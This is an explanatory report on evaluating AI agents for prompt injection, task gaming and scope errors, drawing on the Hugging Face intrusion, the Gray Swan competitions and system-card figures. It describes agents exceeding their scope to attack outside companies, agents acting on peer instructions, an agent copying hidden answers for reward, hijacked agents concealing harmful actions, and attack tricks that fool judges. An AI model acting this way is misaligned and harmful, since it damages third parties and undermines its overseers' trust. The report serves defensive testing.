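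Under METR's guidelines, evaluators begin with basic work, such as training the model to use its tools and giving it the best available harness. They practise on one set of tasks, measure on another, and sort the failures by cause. A "spurious" failure has an easy, general fix, as when a bug cuts off the task instructions, and the evaluators either repair it or count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, counts as a failure if the evaluators tried to fix that kind of problem during practice and couldn't. METR classed ethical refusals as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them, so a model that refuses a dangerous task it could do is not rated safer for refusing.

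Evaluators cannot do all the elicitation that others might do later, so the guidelines allow for a safety margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company considers a model dangerous if it scores 50% on a test, and the model scores 30% after moderate effort. If the evaluators expect later improvements to add at most 15 points, the projected score of 45% is still under the limit. The evaluators must declare that they believe the margin is sufficient and know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score. METR also suggested testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act less capable until it sees a password. Good elicitation should bring out the model's full ability without the password.

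METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as reasoned guesses. Developers now commit to many of the same methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to use fine-tuning, optimised prompts, several agents and whatever tools help most. The company would then extrapolate this effort to the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers scored the plan at 75% on this point. They wanted to know what resources the company thought those attackers had, and how much compute it would use for fine-tuning. In its hacking evaluations in 2026, OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow.

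Outside testers may have less time for this than before. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*AI's alarming new skill*, 2026) that the time for testing a model before release had shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing period was so short and partly because Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

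More effort does not solve every measurement problem. In 2024, METR mainly worried that models would score too low. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem was that some successes might not be genuine. Fortune (2026) reported that the model tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities.

### OpenAI's production-harness comparison

The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion was a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must develop working attacks on vulnerable software. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block such work in its products. Afterwards, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its assigned task while working on ExploitGym. It then compared the usual research setup with the system prompt and harness of its products.

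OpenAI gives the result twice in the technical report, each time for a different product. At the start of the alignment discussion, it writes that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt, a claim it repeats in its blog post. Later, it describes a drop to "less than one-percent relative to baseline" with the production harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary only in the Codex passage. The figures agree, because a drop to less than 1% of the baseline is a reduction of more than 100-fold, but it is unclear whether they come from one experiment or two.

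Neither passage gives the absolute rates, which strongly affect how likely a test is to find a compromise. If the baseline were 50%, a 100-fold drop would leave a rate of 0.5%, and a thousand runs would almost certainly include at least one compromise. If the baseline were 1%, the same drop would leave a rate of 0.01%, and a thousand runs would have only about a 10% chance of including one. "Can drop" also allows for models or settings in which the effect was smaller.

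Even taken at face value, the comparison measures propensity, or what agents did while trying to solve a task when nobody was trying to turn them against the infrastructure. An attacker who could replace the system prompt or run the model in their own harness might keep all or nearly all of the original 100-fold advantage.

### The dispute over safeguards-off testing

Results from tests with safeguards off exaggerate the risk that ordinary customers will encounter. Axios pointed out that the public versions of OpenAI's models carry stronger safeguards than the ones that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, would have caught most of the dangerous actions in each run it reviewed. Digital Watch reported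 that AISI stresses that its own hacking tests do not necessarily reflect what the public can access, and that its simulated networks lack some real defences, such as people actively responding to an attack.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the July agents did the kind of thing ExploitGym systems are designed to do, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Two experts in IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* also blamed the test setup. One of them, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos, said the test belonged in an environment with no internet connection. These critics have a point about containment, but the agents' ability was real even if the sandbox was poorly built. The benchmark's purpose also doesn't explain why the agents attacked a company outside their task.

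The best reply to the objection is that developers themselves often run models without safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often lack them. The July intrusion came from one of these workloads, so Hugging Face faced a model running without safeguards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all tool use by Astra, inside and outside the company, which should narrow the gap in safeguards between internal and external use.

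Safeguards also fail when they are on. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injection against Astra with its safeguards enabled succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time when attackers had 15 attempts per scenario. Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open model can run it without the developer's classifiers. OpenAI expects open models to soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

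Developers also have a practical reason to test without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers set their danger thresholds by asking which capabilities would pose intolerable risks "in the absence of sufficient safeguards". A developer can't work out how strong its safeguards need to be from a test that already includes them. It makes sense to run the same test with and without safeguards at the same budget, because the difference is an estimate of how much protection the company would lose if the safeguards failed. A company that only buys access to a model usually can't switch off the developer's safeguards, but it can still run an assume-breach test on its own systems.

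Switching off the safeguards makes the test more dangerous, because preventing harm then depends more on containment. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would start giving outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations.

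## Telling prompt injection from task gaming

Suppose a test ends with the coding agent using the deployment token to change production. The log shows what the agent did, but that action can have at least four causes, and each needs a different fix.

In prompt injection, the agent follows instructions planted by a third party, such as a ticket that tells it to deploy a certain file. In task gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, the agent meets the measured goal of its task in a way the task's author did not intend. It might alter a production setting because nothing else makes a broken test pass. A malicious user asks for the harmful change directly. In a case of mistaken scope, the agent wrongly believes that a real system is part of the exercise. It might change a production system because it thinks the system is a test copy.

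| Cause | Whose goal the action serves | Change that should make the action rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A third party's | Removing the planted instructions |
| Task gaming | The user's, or the score that stands in for it | Making the task solvable by the intended route |
| Malicious user | The user's, which is harmful | Replacing the user's request |
| Mistaken scope | The user's | Telling the agent which systems are real and off limits |

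### Questions to ask about a logged run

A tester who has the log and can run the agent again can work through five questions:

1. Whose goal did the action serve? If the user's request asks for the harm, the cause is a malicious user.
2. Did the agent read untrusted content before it acted, including notes stored from earlier sessions? If not, prompt injection is out.
3. Does the action recur without that content?
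4. Does it recur when the task is solvable?
5. What had the agent been told about scope, and what did it believe when it acted?

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, separates the user's task from the attacker's and counts an attack as successful when the agent's actions fulfil the attacker's task. The two tasks are easy to tell apart when the attacker's needs an extra tool, as when a request to summarise emails ends in a money transfer. It is harder when both tasks use the same tools. An agent asked to summarise a document and publish the result might publish text that the attacker chose, and only the content of the call would look wrong. Asking the agent for its reasons is unreliable, because an agent under an attacker's influence can produce a plausible justification for what it did.

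Sometimes the log seems to be enough to identify prompt injection. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes an agent whose user asked it to read the latest email about a project. The email contained instructions to send private address data to an outsider, and the agent followed them. The planted instructions appeared before the action and matched it exactly, and the user had asked for nothing like it.

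Most logs are less clear, because agents read untrusted content in nearly every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause from a coincidence. They looked at ActBench, a collection of agent-safety tests, where responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. Those responses also carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the first figure doesn't show that attacks are more likely to succeed when they arrive that way.

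### Removing the suspect content

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want testers to restore the agent's environment to a saved point before the action, change only the history the agent sees, and let the same agent continue. If the suspect text is a paragraph in a ticket, the tester replaces it with harmless text of the same length, so that a shorter history can't explain the result. The tester should also record where the text was. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the same planted instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's README or to-do file as when it was in a code or data file. A removal test on a data file is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would respond to the same words in a README.

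Restoring an environment exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copy had left out the position of the random-number generator that decided when a tool would fail. Saving and restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem. Checking the final grade would not have revealed it either, because the grade never changed.

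Even a perfect removal test can flag a legitimate source. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but leaves out her account number. The agent looks it up with a banking tool. The transfer could not happen without the tool's answer, but the user authorised it. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) treats an action as suspicious when it depends more on an untrusted source than on the user's request. Ahad and colleagues reconstructed that measure and tested it on 24 matched cases, moving one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The measure moved towards "attack" in all 24. On average, it moved further than when they replaced the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as sending the money to somebody else.

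The removal test shows what an action depended on. To see whether the action was allowed, the tester has to go back to the user's request. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) uses the term "source role" for a text's intended status as an instruction or as data. The trusted request and the channel determine this role, however much the text sounds like an order.

AttriGuard, a method from He and colleagues, is designed to avoid the problem. It weakens the commands in outside content but keeps the facts, then checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call. This is closer to the right comparison, since Alice's account number would stay in the content, but it is not reliable enough to decide a case alone. When Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on their matched cases, it blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

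### Repairing the task and stating the scope

To find out whether an impossible task caused the agent to take a forbidden route, the tester needs a version of the task that looks the same but has a working solution. The new run has to begin before the agent meets the obstacle. Editing the history just before the forbidden action is not enough, because by then the agent may have spent hours on failed attempts and altered its environment.

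The Hugging Face intrusion shows why this comparison is useful. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (about 22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. However, agents also joined the board more often when they had larger reasoning budgets, and an agent with an unsolvable task tends to use more of its budget. Running solvable versions of the same tasks with the same budgets would show how much of the association came from the tasks being impossible.

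Judging whether an agent exceeded its scope requires checking its instructions as well as its reasoning. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompt incorrectly stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

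That seems fair for the early part of the runs, but an agent's belief can change during a run. In all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but none of the runs stopped because of it. Anthropic explains that the model took the real system to be part of the challenge, but reports this reasoning in only two of the runs. The other two look more like task gaming from the point of recognition onward. The tester should therefore note what the agent believed at each serious action rather than assign one belief to the whole run.

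Re-running the test with a clearly stated scope helps, but if the agent then takes fewer forbidden actions, it may have misunderstood the scope before, or it may have understood it and needed a firmer instruction. Either could explain why GPT-6 Astra took fewer malicious actions when its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

### A two-by-two experiment

An agent may read planted instructions while it is stuck on an impossible task. Testers can separate the two influences by running the agent with each alone, with both and with neither. The rates in the following example are invented. Each is the share of runs in which the coding agent crosses the boundary and changes production.

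| | Clean content | Injected content |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable task | 1% | 15% |
| Impossible task | 12% | 40% |

The impossible task alone adds 11 percentage points to the baseline of 1%, and the injection alone adds 14. With both, the rate is 40%, so the combination adds 14 points beyond the 26% (1 + 11 + 14) expected if the effects were additive. One plausible reason is that a stuck agent is already looking for another way forward, and the planted instruction provides one.

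The size and direction of this extra effect depend on the scale used to measure it. Logistic regression, a common statistical method, uses odds instead of percentage points. Adding the separate effects on that scale predicts a rate of about 70%, so the combination looks weaker than expected. Percentage points are better here because the company wants to know how many crossings a repair would prevent.

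Repairing the task would lower the rate from 40% to 15%, a reduction of 25 points, and removing the injection would lower it to 12%, a reduction of 28. These reductions add up to 53 points, although the worst condition is only 39 points above the baseline, because either repair also removes the 14 points that come from the combination. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the crossings were caused by the injection rather than the task. If somebody needs a split anyway, the Shapley value averages each cause's contribution over both orders of adding them, which gives 18 points to the task and 21 to the injection. These add up to 39, but neither is the reduction a repair would achieve. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a Shapley estimator for such interactions.

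The example also shows why one re-run is not enough. Suppose a tester is investigating a crossing from the condition with both causes. A single re-run would end without a crossing 88% of the time if the tester removed the injected content, 85% of the time if the tester made the task solvable, and 60% of the time if the tester changed nothing. One re-run without a crossing is therefore weak evidence that the injection or the task caused the original crossing. Testers need many repetitions of the unchanged run as a control.

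This is a problem for *CausalFlow* (2026), which tries several replacements for a step, re-runs everything after it each time, and counts the step as responsible for a failure if at least one re-run changes the outcome. With the invented agent, three irrelevant replacements would have about a 94% chance of producing at least one run without a crossing. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids this problem by comparing distributions of outcomes over repeated runs.

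Measuring the combined effect takes more runs than measuring the effect of either cause alone. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval around the 14 points would be about 0 to 28. With 400, it would be about 7 to 21. Also varying whether the scope is stated clearly would double the number of conditions to eight.

### Messages from other agents

The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion read requests and assignments from other agents on their message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, think the agents may have taken these as instructions. This resembles prompt injection, because the text came from a third party and a forbidden action followed. But the messages appealed to a goal the readers already had, which was to get a passing score on the same benchmark.

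Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives: 97 wanted information about the program that scored them, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This agent had not mistaken the scope, but either of the other explanations could still account for its behaviour.

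Some agents went further and ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Ordinary task gaming doesn't explain this well, since these agents were giving up the score that gaming is meant to secure, although some believed they had already lost it. There was also no attacker in the usual sense, because the agents giving the orders were trying to pass too.

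Whether a peer's message counts as an instruction depends on what the user has delegated. AttriGuard, a defense by He and colleagues, does not try to cover requests such as "Complete the to-do list in this file", because anyone who can edit the file can add an item that the user has, in effect, approved in advance. In many systems, one agent assigns work to others, and its messages are instructions by design. Messages on the July message board had no such authority. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a specific collaboration tool, and believes the habit spread from there to improvised channels.

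Checking the sender's identity doesn't solve this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a compromised peer as a "semi-trusted principal" that passes malicious instructions along its normal channel, so authenticating the channel isn't enough. Some of the July agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but a signature could only identify the agent that sent an order, not establish that it had any right to give one. Project documentation poses a similar problem. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) points out that an agent reads a README while installing software, so any instruction in it looks like part of the job.

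Testers can find out which parts of a peer message affect the agent by running several versions of it. One version keeps the facts, such as the location of a file, and drops the request. If the agent still crosses the boundary as often, the message mainly helped it to game its task. If the crossings depend on the request, the message worked more like an injection. If both the request and the impossible task matter, "mixed" is the accurate label. Another version keeps every word but attributes it to a tool or a document, which shows how much the agent's behavior depends on the message coming from a peer. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, the rate at which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim differed by 23 to 93 points depending on whether the identical text appeared as the model's own thought or came from elsewhere.

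### From the label to the repair

The remedy for prompt injection is to keep data separate from instructions. One system, CaMeL, does this by planning the work before the agent reads any outside content. He et al. found that CaMeL stopped all the fixed attacks they tried but reduced useful work by about 20%. Separating data from instructions would not help against task gaming. In the two-by-two example, a company that diagnosed only injection and blocked it completely would still see crossings in 12% of runs on the impossible task.

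Developers need to address task gaming by fixing the tasks and rewards. OpenAI found that during training, one agent broke into the place where a hidden reference program was stored and copied the answer. The agent was rewarded for this, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Removing unsolvable tasks gives agents one less reason to look for such routes, and better grading avoids rewarding those that find them. To counter prompt injection through peer messages, OpenAI plans to train agents to withstand manipulation over unverified channels.

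When an agent mistakes its scope, the first fix is to state which systems it may touch. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated this clearly. The July agents at OpenAI often knew they were out of scope, so a clearer statement would have told them little, though it might still have restrained some of them. A malicious user already knows what is out of bounds, so the remedies in that case are refusals, classifiers and limits on the user's account.

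Boundary controls restrict the action itself, whatever led to it. Removing the deployment token from builds of unreviewed code would stop the coding agent from using it in all four cases. Narrow credentials and limits on egress, including indirect routes through shared services, also work regardless of the cause. Isolating agents from one another also removes the channel for peer messages, since the July board depended on a package service that many agents could write to. Siddik notes that one event can be both a failure to respect a boundary and a technical route through it, so an incident record should name both the cause and the boundary that failed.

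These controls are much weaker when the forbidden action needs the same access as the task. An agent that is allowed to send money to Alice would use the same tool and credential if an attacker persuaded it to send the money to Mallory, so removing the credential to stop the transfer to Mallory would also block the one to Alice.

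## Testing with planted instructions

When a harmful action needs the same access as the agent's legitimate work, a company needs to know how easily a planted instruction could get the agent to take that action. Testers measure this by planting instructions themselves and counting how often the agent carries them out.

### The parts of an injection test

The test starts from a legitimate task, such as having a coding agent fix a broken login page that a customer has reported. The tester then picks a channel that an attacker could plausibly control, such as the text of that customer's ticket, and leaves the rest of the environment unchanged. The text planted there tries to bring about a target action, such as using the deployment token, which the tester has replaced with a canary. The tester also sets an attack budget, which specifies how many versions of the ticket the attacker may file and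 what the attacker learns after each failure. After every run, a program checks whether anything has used the canary.

AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a task, and the agent comes across data containing planted instructions for a second task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the second task.

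Testers have to decide how far the target action should be from the agent's normal work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which the harmful actions all resembled what the agent was already doing. For instance, attackers had to get an agent that was sorting email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that its user would miss the deadline. The attackers could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, which is much more than a real outsider would usually know.

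The agent's own account of a run is poor evidence, because a hijacked agent may leave the harmful action out of its final message. Dziemian and colleagues made concealment part of the attacker's task. In most scenarios, a program looked for the harmful tool call, and an AI judge then scored how well the final message hid the attack. Checking for the tool call is close to checking the final state, though a call can fail after the agent makes it.

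The published success rates mostly count attacks that passed both checks, one on the agent's action and one on its final message, so they understate how often the agents did harm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a published rate of 8.5%, but it took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and its final message met the conditions in roughly half of those cases. More robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action 1% to 3% of the time. The higher figures are the right ones for a ceiling, because a missed deadline does the same harm whether or not the agent mentions it.

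Attackers can also fool an AI judge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives examples from an earlier competition. One participant had to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade, and passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another had to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. This participant told the agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, and it agreed to charge ten times the legal price. The organisers class this as a false positive because the agent believed the price was fair. A check on the final state would record only the sale at $350 a vial, which is probably what matters to the buyer.

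### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses a list of attack texts written in advance, often for other models. It takes few resources to run, is repeatable, and is good for checking that an old weakness has not come back. An adaptive attacker studies one target and rewrites the attack based on the target's responses.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured the difference on a single model in its January 2025 study, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It used AgentDojo to test the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models of the time. The strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then wrote new attacks using a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of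 the time. The new attacks also did well in AgentDojo's other three environments, which they were not designed for. Because the model was the same in both measurements, the 70-percentage-point increase came from the attackers' work.

CAISI also tried each attack 25 times instead of once, using five target actions that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had a 57% chance on every try, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so some must have failed nearly every time. The average also gives sending a harmless email the same weight as running a malicious program. Attacks often got the agent to download and run such a program, which could open the way to many other attacks, so that result is more informative about the ceiling than the average.

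In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to working, and kept the best ones to change further. One version used an AI model that learned from the scores, another used a model to rewrite the most promising texts, and a third calculated changes from the target model's internal values. Over 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

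Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the outside content to keep the model focused on it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences of this type, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In one case it succeeded by presenting the malicious action as a step the user's task required. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. Separate programs that screen for injections did little better, although Nasr and colleagues still think they are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

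A defence that has been tested only against fixed attacks therefore has no measured ceiling. An action is in the reachable set if *some* strategy within the budget brings it about, and a fixed test doesn't search for such a strategy. It tries a few strategies chosen beforehand, which the designers of the defence may well have had in mind too. A score of 1% on those strategies is almost no evidence of how the defence would perform against a different one.

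Nasr and colleagues did not measure a ceiling for a stated budget either. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences worked, and did not establish how few resources an attack would need. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. That compares one program with hundreds of people, but it is still a good reason not to rely on automated attackers alone. A failed adaptive attack also doesn't show that a defence is secure.

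### The competition of March and April 2025

The largest public test of this kind at the time ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan hosted it, the UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored it, and the prizes were worth $171,800. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Over 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of harmful behaviour it faced.

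Participants attacked either directly, by trying as the user to talk the agent out of its rules, or indirectly, through prompt injection. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. Some of the difference may come from the attackers' goals rather than the channel, because the two kinds of attack did not always have the same targets. One category, in which the agent had to adopt a harmful objective, has no results for indirect attacks.

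The paper's average success rate over both kinds is 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks is only 3.4%. The paper divides successes by user sessions rather than by attacks, and a participant could presumably try several attacks in one session. If the 12.7% applies to all sessions together, there were about 490,000 sessions, each with between three and four attacks on average. This is only an inference, since the paper gives no session count and does not reconcile the two figures.

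The organisers also picked 4,700 of the successful attacks to make a benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten, most models failed on nearly all of them, and with 100, almost every model did. Each of these attacks had already worked on at least one model, and a model fails on a behaviour if any one attack succeeds. The curve therefore measures how quickly a set of proven attacks produces one success per behaviour, which is a different quantity from the 12.7% and the 3.4%.

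Models have become much better at resisting such tests since then. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the attack success rate on ART stayed close to zero even at 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary on a personal website. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that a new benchmark has since replaced ART because Claude models resisted almost all of its attacks. Those attacks were more than a year old by then, and a model that resists all of them may still be vulnerable to new ones.

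### The competitions that followed

Gray Swan now repeats the exercise with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues analyse the first round, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon helped design the scenarios, so the competition was not fully independent of the developers.

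All 13 models failed at least once. The participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. They could try an attack repeatedly before asking for a verdict, and submitted 67,634 attacks for judging. Dividing by submissions instead of attempts gives 12.8%, so the choice of denominator matters a lot. Both percentages are almost the same as in the 2025 competition, which seems to be a coincidence. The per-attempt rates of 3.4% in 2025 and 3.2% here don't show that nothing improved in between, because the models, scenarios and conditions for success were all different.

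An agent can also be vulnerable in many scenarios even when few attempts succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust of the 13 models, with an attack success rate of 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts. Attackers still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of scenarios broken is more useful for estimating a ceiling, since an attacker needs only one working attack for the action he wants. Successful attacks also kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

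Attack success rates varied with the surface, the kind of system the agent works through. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time on agents that called tools, 3.13% on those that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% on coding agents. This order didn't hold for every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it called tools. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of the models, so a product that leaves it on may behave differently.

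After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed list of attacks that worked on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. If testers have to use a fixed list, they should build it from attacks that worked on the most resistant models they can find.

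The results also depended heavily on a few skilled people. One participant wrote a template that presents the situation to the agent as a simulation, and with minor changes it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without him, the measured rates for several models would probably have been lower. A more skilled participant, or another month of attempts, could have produced higher rates, so the results are strictly lower bounds. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Dziemian and colleagues that their rates are an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, although they are right that real attackers usually know less about the target. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes security evaluation as a continuously moving target for much the same reason.

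### Figures from the 2026 system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's are the most detailed on prompt injection. VentureBeat summarised the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 and, later, the card for Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a comparison of Claude Opus 5, released in July, with other companies' models. The comparison uses ART's replacement, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes. According to TechFeed, the replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

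OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card. Direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, placed in material such as emails, web pages and code repositories, succeeded 3.77% of the time.

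| Model | Surface | Attack budget | Safeguards | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | Off | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt | Off | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | On | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
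| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 attempt, adaptive | Off | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 attempt, adaptive | On | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces | 1 attempt, fixed list | Unclear | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces | 15 attempts, fixed list | Unclear | 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces | 15 attempts, fixed list | Unclear | 20.0% | Schneier |
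| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect tests | Per attempt, GPT-Red | Unclear | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The comparison that Schneier reproduces is the fairest between companies, because every model faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. Besides the figures in the table, it gives these attack success rates within 15 attempts: 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The differences are large enough to matter to a buyer, but the attacks come from a fixed list, and Anthropic helped to develop the benchmark. Gray Swan also gives developers the competition attacks on their own models to help them make those models more robust, so a model may do well partly because its developer has prepared it for similar attacks.

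For GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at Gray Swan's scenarios, while 3.77% is the share of single attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's own environments. The two figures are therefore compatible, but converting one into the other would require the same attacker and the same scenarios. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol.

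In the coding tests, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, yet an attacker beat the later Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts. The later model may be worse at resisting attacks, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios seem more likely explanations. Opus 4.8 faced Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which adapts to its target. Whatever the reason, the 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 doesn't prove that no attacker could beat coding agents of this generation.

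Safeguards help less against an attacker who can keep trying. They cut the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding by about 70%. They cut the success rate over 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface by only 27%, from 78.6% to 57.1%. The models and surfaces differ, so the number of attempts probably explains only part of the gap. A company whose agent reads tickets from the public should ask for the success rate over many attempts, because an attacker can file another ticket with almost no effort.

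Results for browser agents have changed fastest. In late 2025 Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment against Opus 4.5. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional attackers work on 129 web environments that it had kept out of training, and VentureBeat's headline figure is 31% before safeguards. That may be a share of environments rather than of individual attacks, in which case it cannot be compared with the 8.0%. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also lists prompt injection among the areas where Opus 5 improved most as an agent. The zero rate is a strong result for one product, but it does not carry over to another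 company's browser agent that runs the same model without Anthropic's software.

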